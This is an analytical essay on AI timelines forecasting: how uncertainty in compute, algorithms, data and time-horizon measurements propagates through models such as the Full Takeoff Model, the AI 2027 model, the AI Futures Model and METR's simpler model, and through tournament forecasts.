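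That dependence may be modest over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match that model, so the new algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At the 10²⁵ operations the company used in 2025, they would have cut it by a factor of 2.5. These savings are 0.52 OOMs at the new scale and 0.40 at the old one, so less than a quarter of the measured progress depends on the extra compute. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over intervals this short, and thinks they should publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale. Those figures would measure this part of the correlation directly.

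One reason to expect a stronger link between compute and algorithms is that an innovation that helps only in large runs looks unimpressive in a small trial, so researchers who are short of compute may never notice it. The strength of the link is very uncertain because the experiments behind it are small. Epoch AI points out that they used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and far fewer for LSTMs, while the conclusions drawn from them concern runs of 10²³.

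### Reading two trends from one history

Compute and algorithms are hard to separate when newer models use more compute and better algorithms. Suppose a researcher fits capability to the logarithm of training compute and the release date, and treats improvement over time at fixed compute as algorithmic progress. In an ordinary least-squares fit with independent errors of equal variance, if log compute and date have a correlation of r among the models, the errors in the two estimated slopes have a correlation of exactly −r.

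If compute and date have a correlation of 0.9 and each is measured in its own standard deviations, the standard error of each slope is 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard error of the sum of the slopes is 27% smaller than in the uncorrelated case. The researcher can therefore estimate the combined rate of progress quite well but learns little about how to divide it between compute and date.

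METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. In one fit, compute might account for 0.36 of this and algorithms for 0.16, while in another the shares are reversed. Both fits predict 0.52 if compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, the first fit predicts 0.34 and the second 0.44. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, both predict 0.26. For this forecast, knowing whether algorithmic progress would slow with compute matters more than knowing how to divide up past progress.

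The paper by Whitfill and colleagues also shows how estimates of two trends can be negatively correlated when the trends themselves are positively linked. Their theory implies that faster growth in compute causes faster algorithmic progress. To estimate that progress, they divide the growth of the time horizon by the horizon's response to compute, which gives the growth of effective compute, and then subtract the growth of training compute. The result is a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 37. If their estimate of training compute growth were 0.1 OOM a year too high, their estimate of algorithmic progress would be 0.1 OOM a year too low.

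These are consistent because the subtraction splits a fixed total, the past growth of effective compute. Future growth isn't fixed, so both parts can turn out high together. A forecaster who copied the negative correlation from a statistical fit into a Monte Carlo simulation of future growth could get its sign wrong. In the three-input example, using −0.5 when the true correlation is 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 1.00 OOM instead of 1.61.

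Even without this mistake, the historical estimates are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's survey of them, the error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, or 0.04 to 2.5 OOM. Simple fits to a handful of models have produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. More elaborate fits usually assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this might make the growth rate in one prominent estimate up to nine times slower. The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

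Ho and colleagues used the Shapley method to divide the progress between pairs of models into shares for compute and algorithms. The method divides progress fairly once the slopes are known, but it can't correct slopes that are estimated imprecisely. Controlled experiments are more informative because a researcher can hold compute fixed while changing the algorithm or the data.

### Data

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are 1.08 and 0.57 OOMs, so data contributed about two thirds of the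 gain.

The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so better data helped old and new recipes about equally. Progress in data and progress in algorithms could still be correlated, since the same investment may pay for both. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

The split could be quite different for leading models. GPT-4's training run was about two million times as large as the largest in this experiment. Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less for big models, which have capacity to spare. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Compute and algorithms would then be complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

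The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. In the three-input example, this gives A and D a correlation of 1. If C is independent of both, the standard deviation of the forecast rises from 1.34 to 1.56 OOM. Learning A now also reveals D, so it cuts the standard deviation by 36% instead of 20%, while learning C cuts it by 23% instead of 33%. This simplifying assumption is therefore enough to make algorithms a better subject for investigation than compute.

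It is doubtful that compute, algorithms and data grow in proportion, because data might run out, whereas ideas for algorithms have no such obvious limit. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected that, if trends continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

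The interval for the stock of text spans one OOM of data but two OOMs of compute, because developers who follow the standard advice increase model size and data at the same rate, so ten times the data goes with a hundred times the compute. At 0.7 OOM of compute growth a year, two OOMs is almost three years of uncertainty about when the text runs out. Many developers use up the stock sooner by training smaller models on much more data than the standard advice recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Reusing text helps only up to a point. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, carefully selected dataset work less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

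Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could make the stock of human text less important. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT learned from a larger model and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers now use synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han didn't test how far it can extend a dataset without making the model worse. They argue that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data can't extend a dataset very far.

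Synthetic data also changes which inputs move together. Generating it takes compute, and good synthetic data generally requires a good model, which also takes compute to train. If synthetic data works well, D should rise with C, and learning C would give some information about D. If it works badly, the stock of human text becomes a limit, as in the earlier bottleneck example, and learning C narrows the forecast only when compute runs short before data does. A forecaster who is unsure how well synthetic data works is therefore unsure how closely C and D are correlated, and should include the success of synthetic data as a separate input.

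### The 2026 record of pretraining loss

The theory, the statistical fits and most timelines models rely on growth rates from before 2026, and new evidence suggests that at least one of these rates has since changed. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using it to set shared safety standards.

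In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

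A standard scaling law relates loss to effective compute:

loss − floor = constant × (effective compute)^(−a),

where the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Differentiating gives

rate of fall in loss = a × (loss − floor) × growth rate of effective compute.

As the loss approaches the floor, the same growth in effective compute lowers it more slowly. If the floor and the exponent a stayed the same, effective compute in pretraining must therefore have grown more than seven times as fast after the break as before it. An algorithm that works better at scale could raise a, which would reduce the growth needed.

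The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. OpenAI made little progress in pretraining during years when the industry trend was for training compute to grow fivefold annually. The company most likely to reach a milestone first can depart from a steady industry trend for years.

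OpenAI's models still became much more capable during that time. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that doesn't affect pretraining loss (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). General capability indices have a break at a different time. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Techkoll reports that two such indices show no break in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss does. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

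The 2026 break could be evidence for or against a correlation between compute and algorithms, depending on its cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at once. In that case compute and algorithms jumped together, which supports a positive correlation. If AI systems sped up the research instead, algorithms jumped without a matching jump in compute, which weakens the link. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the break is partly an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Knowing the training compute of the 13 models would do much to settle the question, because it would show how much of the faster fall came from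 larger runs.

Forecasters who extrapolate a steady trend usually base the spread of their forecast on how closely past data fit the line. That spread can be far too narrow because it leaves out the chance that the trend will change. For example, someone who had fitted a line to OpenAI's loss through 2025 would have seen no reason in the data to expect a fall of 0.156 a year.

The possibility of a break that affects both inputs also creates correlation. Suppose compute and algorithms are each expected to grow by 0.6 OOM a year for three years, and the ordinary uncertainties in their total growth are independent, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8 OOM. Suppose there is also a 10% chance, independent of those uncertainties, that both growth rates double for the whole period. If they do, each input gains an extra 1.8 OOM. This possibility adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.8² = 0.29 to their covariance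 and to each of their variances, which raises their correlation from zero to 0.27. A forecaster who estimated the correlation only from years without such a break would miss this effect.

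## What runs of AI timelines models show

A Monte Carlo run of a timelines model shows what the modelers' assumptions imply, including how much learning one input would narrow the forecast if those assumptions were right. It does not test whether they are right. If the modelers entered an input as a single number, that input explains none of the variance in the run, however uncertain it is in reality.

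Three AI timelines models have attracted enough attention for people outside the original teams to rerun, criticize or simplify them. Their builders designed few of the published runs to measure how much learning one input narrows the forecast, so inferring this from the runs takes some care.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model forecasts when AI will be able to perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which Davidson calls AGI. Two inputs determine how much progress is needed. One is the training requirement, the number of operations it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2022, which has a median of about 10³⁶. The other is the gap between partial and full automation, which is how much more effective compute AGI needs than an AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of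 10,000. Further inputs describe how fast spending on training and research grows, and how much that research improves chips and algorithms. In the model, AI systems take over more of the research as they cross the gap, so progress speeds up before AGI arrives.

Epoch AI coded the model and describes a run of 10,000 samples in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The 10th percentile for AGI was 2029, the median 2043 and the 90th percentile 2100 or later. The time from 20% to 100% automation of the economy's cognitive tasks had a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The published mean for AGI is 2051, which is about what the percentiles give if every sample without AGI by 2100 counts as 2100. A variance calculated the same way would depend on the year the simulation stops.

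Epoch AI also ran an "aggressive" version that changed only the distribution of the training requirement, lowering its median to about 10³¹ operations. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from about 11% to 28%. Comparing the two runs shows how far the forecast moves if someone adopts a different view of the requirement. It doesn't show how much the forecast would narrow if someone learned the requirement, because the requirement is uncertain in both runs. An analyst could estimate that narrowing by binning the original 10,000 samples by training requirement.

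According to the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* software, its parameter importance analysis ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the length of takeoff. It moves each input from a conservative to an aggressive value (the 5th and 95th percentiles) while holding the others at their best guesses. Takeoff is the period between partial and full automation, so an input that delayed both its start and its end by ten years would rank last, although it would matter a great deal for the date of AGI. The Monte Carlo run can include correlations between groups of inputs, but the importance analysis, like a tornado chart, ignores them. Epoch AI describes the analysis as superficial, which seems fair.

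The funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published a plot of the Monte Carlo results with the date of full automation on one axis and the length of takeoff on the other. The plot shows how the two outputs vary together, but not which input causes this.

If the training requirement in this model is low, the gap is probably small too. A user of the model who preferred a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ operations recommended also cutting the gap from 10,000 to 100, and noted that Davidson's report discusses this link. Keeping the gap at 10,000 with that requirement would mean that an AI trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could perform 20% of cognitive tasks. GPT-4 used almost that much, about 2 × 10²⁵, but Davidson thought the AI of 2023 probably couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks. With a gap of 100, the 20% level rises to 3 × 10²⁷, which doesn't conflict with what GPT-4 could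 do.

Someone who sets the requirement to a low value and leaves the gap unchanged therefore gets an implausible combination, in which partial automation has almost arrived. Learning the requirement would also shift the estimate of the gap and narrow the forecast of how long takeoff lasts, which depends largely on the gap. A lower requirement brings AGI forward by less than it seems to, because it also implies a smaller gap. For a given requirement, a smaller gap means that AI systems start helping with research later, which delays AGI.

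A later update of the model, using evidence up to about the end of 2024, raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and lowered the requirement to about 2 × 10³². The first change alone moved the central date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034, a shift of roughly five years. The second alone moved it from 2040 to 2032, a shift of about eight. Together they moved it to late 2028, a shift of about eleven years rather than thirteen, because each order of magnitude removed from the requirement saves less time when growth is faster.

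The update derived the requirement from the gap. Its author guessed that current systems, at about 10²⁷ effective operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then added the 5.3 OOMs that the model puts between 2.5% and full automation. If a forecaster knows what current systems can automate, the requirement and the remaining gap are almost the same input, because an error of one OOM in the gap makes the requirement wrong by one OOM too. The forecaster can then hope to learn both together, but shouldn't count them as two independent uncertainties.

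### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) describe the model behind its dates. They forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons at an 80% success rate. It sets the current horizon at 15 minutes, with no range. Lifland put the horizon a superhuman coder needs at 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years, and the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that growth is exponential, 10% that it is slower, and 45% that it is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10%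 less time than the one before.

Critics, including Peter Johnson, objected that the model's output hardly changes with the current time horizon. In one rerun that started from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

The main reason is the superexponential case. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

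T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

As n grows, this approaches 10T from below. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table applies the formula to several cases, before the model's other adjustments. It counts a year of work as 2,000 hours and a month as 160, as Lifland and Jurkovic do.

| Start and required horizon | Doublings | Months if exponential | Months if superexponential |
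| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes to 1 month | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes to 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| 7.5 minutes to 10 years | 17.3 | 78 | 38 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Since 45% of the draws are superexponential and most of those finish early, they largely determine the lower half of the distribution. If they all finished before the others, the median forecast would be the 9th percentile of the remaining draws. Progress in the model also speeds up as AI systems begin to help with research, which compresses any remaining differences. Once the superhuman coder exists, algorithmic progress speeds up by a median factor of 8.5.

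Lifland replied that the medians in the critic's graph, which ranged from 2027 to 2035, looked very different. Lifland also argued that it was reasonable for the most likely date to stay around 2027 or 2028, because growth in compute and algorithms would probably slow in about 2029. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

The critics found a real flaw in the model's structure, but it has little effect on how much a more precise measurement of the current horizon would narrow the forecast. A measurement error of a factor of two is one doubling, which shifts the forecast by 4.5 months in the exponential case and by less than one month in the superexponential case. The required horizon has an 80% interval almost 14 doublings wide. Even in a purely exponential model, learning the exact current horizon would barely narrow the forecast,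 because forecasters already know it far better than the required horizon.

The 15-nanosecond test also set an input without resolving it. Someone who really learned that AI systems could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would stop expecting horizons to grow superexponentially soon. Lifland and Jurkovic now make this point on their page, and in May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that the chance of superexponential growth starts lower and rises as horizons lengthen.

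Learning the shape of growth would be much more useful, though it could widen the forecast. In the table, the interval for the required horizon corresponds to 13 months of uncertainty if growth is superexponential and 62 months if exponential. A forecaster who learned that growth was exponential would expect a later date and have much more reason to investigate what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

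In the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that has mastered a benchmark of research engineering tasks. They then add up the months needed to close the gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder. These gaps include working in very large codebases and working without automatic feedback. They draw the sizes of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one capability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too.

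That choice strongly affects how much a forecaster can learn from one gap. Using Lifland's ranges for the six gaps other than the time horizon, measured at the 2024 pace of progress, the total would have a standard deviation of about 100 months if the gaps were independent. Learning how long it will take until AI can work without external feedback would cut this by 27%. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation is about 146 months, and the same knowledge cuts it by 47%. Lifland and Jurkovic give a reason for a positive correlation but no data for that value, so the larger cut comes mostly from their judgment.

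Lifland's May 2025 revision included a table showing how much each change moved the median. For the time-horizon method, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months, and the new treatment of superexponential growth added 5. New schedules for the growth of compute and of the research workforce left the median unchanged. Those two inputs could still matter, because a change that has its effect mainly in the 2030s can alter the upper tail of a forecast without moving its median. The revision as a whole widened Lifland's 80% interval, which had run from October 2025 to 2039 and now ran from April 2026 to 2052.

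The original code also had a bug that investigating the inputs would not have revealed. It exaggerated how much AI systems would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which made the median about nine months too early.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with one that has three stages. The first extrapolates METR's time horizons, allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, and ends when AI can do all of a project's coding. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third covers AI research after that, as AI systems improve themselves.

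The model's builders correlated some of its inputs, assuming that if coding ability improves quickly with effective compute, research taste probably does too. Learning about the first stage should therefore reveal something about the later ones, and the builders published a result that shows how much.

One measure of how aggressive a run is after coding is automated is how long each successive doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take if only research taste improved. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs, and 17% of runs are at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 model, in which each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% are at least that aggressive.

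Learning that a superhuman coder had arrived in 2027 would raise the probability of a very fast takeoff from 17% to 35%, but it would leave the forecaster less certain whether one was coming. The variance of this yes-or-no question would rise from 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.14 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. Averaged over both possibilities, that the coder arrived in 2027 and that it didn't, the variance has to fall, though not by much. If 10% of all runs reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 15% of the rest would have a very fast takeoff, and learning whether the coder arrived that year would remove less than 3% of the variance on average. News of a 2027 arrival would change the forecast a lot, but it has little expected value because it is unlikely to come.

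The assumed correlation explains only part of the rise from 17% to 35%. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after coding is automated, which would link early arrival with fast takeoff even if the builders had drawn every input independently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, is not sure the link runs in the right direction. If the milestone takes longer to reach, developers will have accumulated far more compute by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. A forecaster who believed this would treat an early superhuman coder as weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, or even evidence against one. More runs of the model can't settle the disagreement, since every run uses the correlation the builders chose.

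The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis and made the five most influential inputs the main sliders on the model's website. Outside users have mostly focused on one, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this input alone can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

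The late end of that range corresponds to exponential growth. With Kokotajlo's settings for the other inputs, exponential growth gives a date of about 2035, 14 years earlier. Tests that vary one input at a time usually have this weakness, because their results depend on how the other inputs are set. Users also disagree about the required time horizon, which matters more when growth is exponential, as it did in the AI 2027 model.

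METR considers time horizons too poorly defined to settle the shape of growth, and built a model without them. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and METR's has 8, most of them drawn independently. It forecasts the year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development, with a median in 2032. The automated share f depends on effective compute E through an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))),

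where E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

METR's sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time while drawing all the others from their full distributions, then plots the median date. If the inputs are independent, the plotted median is the one a forecaster should adopt after learning that input's value. The two inputs that mattered most were how fast software improvements become harder to find and 1/v, the slowness of automation. The rest had modest effects.

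Under the formula, going from 50% to 99% automation requires ln E to rise by ln 99 / v, or 4.6/v. METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so effective compute must grow by 3.0 to 8.4 OOMs. This wide range is why slowness matters so much. METR also puts the share already automated in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, but with 1/v in the middle of its range, that uncertainty amounts to only 1.4 OOMs.

Learning that automation was slow would move the median past 2036 only if 1/v were above 3.6. If the distribution of 1/v peaks in the middle of its range, the chance of that is about 10%. METR's curves show how far the forecast would move, but not how much uncertainty would remain at each value of the input.

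METR found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions were fairly robust to this simplification. The agreement is reassuring about the larger model's details, but it doesn't independently confirm the forecast, because METR took the basic structure and several guesses from earlier timelines models. One of the AI Futures Model's builders thought the simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. METR's author agreed that an overall view should be less certain than the model's forecast.

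Lifland made a similar adjustment to the AI Futures Model's output. The model's 90th percentile for full coding automation was 2062 with Lifland's inputs, and Lifland moved it to 2085, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. The added spread doesn't come from any input, so learning all 33 inputs wouldn't remove it. An importance ranking calculated from the model's runs therefore overstates each input's share of the forecaster's uncertainty, because it measures only the input's share of the model's variance.

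### Measurement error in time horizons

The time horizon seems to be the easiest of these inputs to resolve, because METR can test a new model and publish a figure. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much that figure depends on its analysis choices. METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks, most of them several times, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the time each task takes a skilled human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time.

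| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correcting for errors and leaving out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row shows a quirk of the method, though it is not a serious alternative. Giving the model a better record on short tasks lowers its 50% time horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

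The correction for task lengths is the most uncertain. METR estimates that a single person's completion time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that a researcher's guess is usually within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the most capable models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the recorded lengths and extrapolated the resulting change in the horizon back to zero noise. For the best models, METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the horizon from 0% to 60%.

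METR considers its choice of tasks a bigger problem than any of these choices of analysis. The choice of tasks already produces confidence intervals that often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and most of the alternative analyses give results within them. Running the same model on the same tasks again would barely narrow those intervals, because the new result would share the errors of the old one. To narrow them, METR would need more tasks, especially long ones, since none in the set takes a human more than 30 hours.

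Learning about one source of error can also reduce the uncertainty from another. Four ways of fitting the curve gave horizons between about 8.4 and 12 hours before the correction for task lengths, and between 6.8 and 7.9 hours after it. Much of the difference between the fits apparently came from how each one responded to noise in the task lengths, so better measurements of those lengths would also resolve part of the disagreement over which curve to use.

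An error in the current horizon has little direct effect on a timelines forecast. The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by 1.2 doublings, or roughly five to eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four to seven months. The same error affects the forecast more through the estimated growth rate. METR found that noise in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise mainly inflates the latest points on the trend.

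Suppose the measured horizon rises eightfold in a year, doubling every 4 months. If the last measurement should have been 36% lower, as METR's correction suggests for Opus 4.6, the horizon actually rose 5.1-fold and doubled every 5.1 months. A milestone 16 doublings away then takes 81 months instead of 64, and the lower starting point adds only 3 more months. A forecaster who treated the current horizon and its growth rate as separate inputs with independent errors would miss most of the benefit of correcting the measurement.

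## What forecasters say they would conclude if one input were known

A timelines model reflects only the links between inputs that its builders included. Researchers can also ask forecasters what they would believe if they knew the value of one input. Forecasters can draw on links that no model contains, though their answers may be inconsistent.

### Tournament forecasts in the Direct Approach

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted risks to humanity and trends in AI. Hadshar, working with the institute, put some of these predictions into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 tool that compares the effective compute available each year with the amount transformative AI requires.

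*Now THIS is forecasting*, by Convergence Analysis, explains that the tool derives that requirement from an imitation test. A judge reads scientific text until 90% sure whether a human or an AI wrote it. Models trained with more compute imitate human text better, so the judge has to read more, and a scaling law estimates how much more. If an AI can keep the judge unsure for the length of a scientific paper, the tool counts it as good enough at science to be transformative. The scaling law assumes a judge who reasons perfectly, and human judges need more text. If they need ten times as much, a human would need 10,000 words to identify an AI that a perfect judge would identify after 1,000. Both this multiple and the length the AI must reach are uncertain, so the requirement has a wide distribution.

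Hadshar left the requirement and the projections for hardware alone and replaced three other inputs.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
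| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The input ranges are only roughly comparable, because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, the tournament's are 90% intervals, and the tournament's question about algorithms was about image classification. Hadshar also gives Epoch AI's range for algorithms as 0.35 to 0.75 in one place, which is even further from the tournament's. Spending growth had the largest effect on the output, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

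The superforecasters' inputs spread the forecast over more years, even though the tournament's ranges for the growth rates are much narrower than Epoch AI's. The probability takes 14 years to rise from 50% to 70% with the default inputs, and 35 years to rise from 50% to 66% with the superforecasters' inputs. The spread is wider because slower growth takes longer to close a given gap. At the middle of each range, algorithms and spending together add about 0.63 OOM a year with the defaults and 0.18 with the superforecasters' inputs. Leaving out hardware, each OOM of uncertainty about the requirement therefore adds 1.6 years of uncertainty about the date with the defaults and 5.5 years with the superforecasters' inputs.

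Hadshar chose values for these inputs without learning their true values. The tool draws its inputs independently, but the tournament's forecasters often linked them when they explained their reasoning. One team expected spending to level off after 2030 because better algorithms and cheaper chips would reduce the cost of training. Another thought developers would care more about efficiency once they ran short of compute. On either view, slow growth in spending is a reason to expect faster algorithmic progress, and the tool leaves out this link. A third team linked spending to data, because it thought a shortage of text might hold spending back.

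The forecasters' own timelines were also much longer than the tool's. With the superforecasters' inputs, the tool gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when the institute asked them directly. The experts gave 16%, compared with 65% from the tool. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because the direct question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, while the tool estimates only when developers could train such an AI. If the figures are taken at face value, replacing the three inputs accounts for 23 of the 72 percentage points between Epoch AI's 76% and the superforecasters' 3.75%, and for 11 of the 60 points between Epoch AI and the experts. The rest must come from the definitions, the inputs that Hadshar kept, or doubts about the model.

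### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

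The participants then re-estimated this probability, assuming that AI had reached various milestones. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. They would have learned little from AI beating humans at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected that by 2027.

These answers also imply what the participants would believe if the milestone weren't reached. Let U be the threefold acceleration and c the event that AI beats humans at month-long projects. For any one person,

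P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + (1 − P(c)) × P(U|not c).

The medians of several people's forecasts needn't satisfy this equation, but suppose each group's medians were the forecasts of a single person, and both people gave c a 30% chance. The superforecaster's probability of an acceleration if c didn't happen would then have to be 3.7%, and the expert's 19.8%. Learning whether c happened would reduce the superforecaster's variance by about 6% on average, and the expert's by practically nothing. If c did happen, the superforecaster would become less certain, because the probability would rise from 8% to 18%, which is closer to 50%.

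METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. This is right if AI succeeds, since the gap between the groups shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But in the example the gap grows to 16 points if AI fails, and the average of the two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is still 12.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

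The average gap stays at 12 points because of how conditional forecasts combine. If two people give c the same probability q, subtracting one person's equation from the other's gives

present gap = q × (gap if c happens) + (1 − q) × (gap if it doesn't).

People can therefore expect an answer to bring their forecasts closer together on average only if they disagree about how likely that answer is. Suppose two people would both put the chance of an acceleration at 40% if c happened and 5% if it didn't, but one gives c an 80% chance and the other 10%. Their forecasts are 33% and 8.5%, and learning whether c happened would move both to the same forecast, either 40% or 5%. Learning an input can also change two people's forecasts a great deal when they already agree.

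The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week discussion in spring 2023 about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants were eleven people concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for the questions, usually ones with an answer by 2030, that would change their minds the most.

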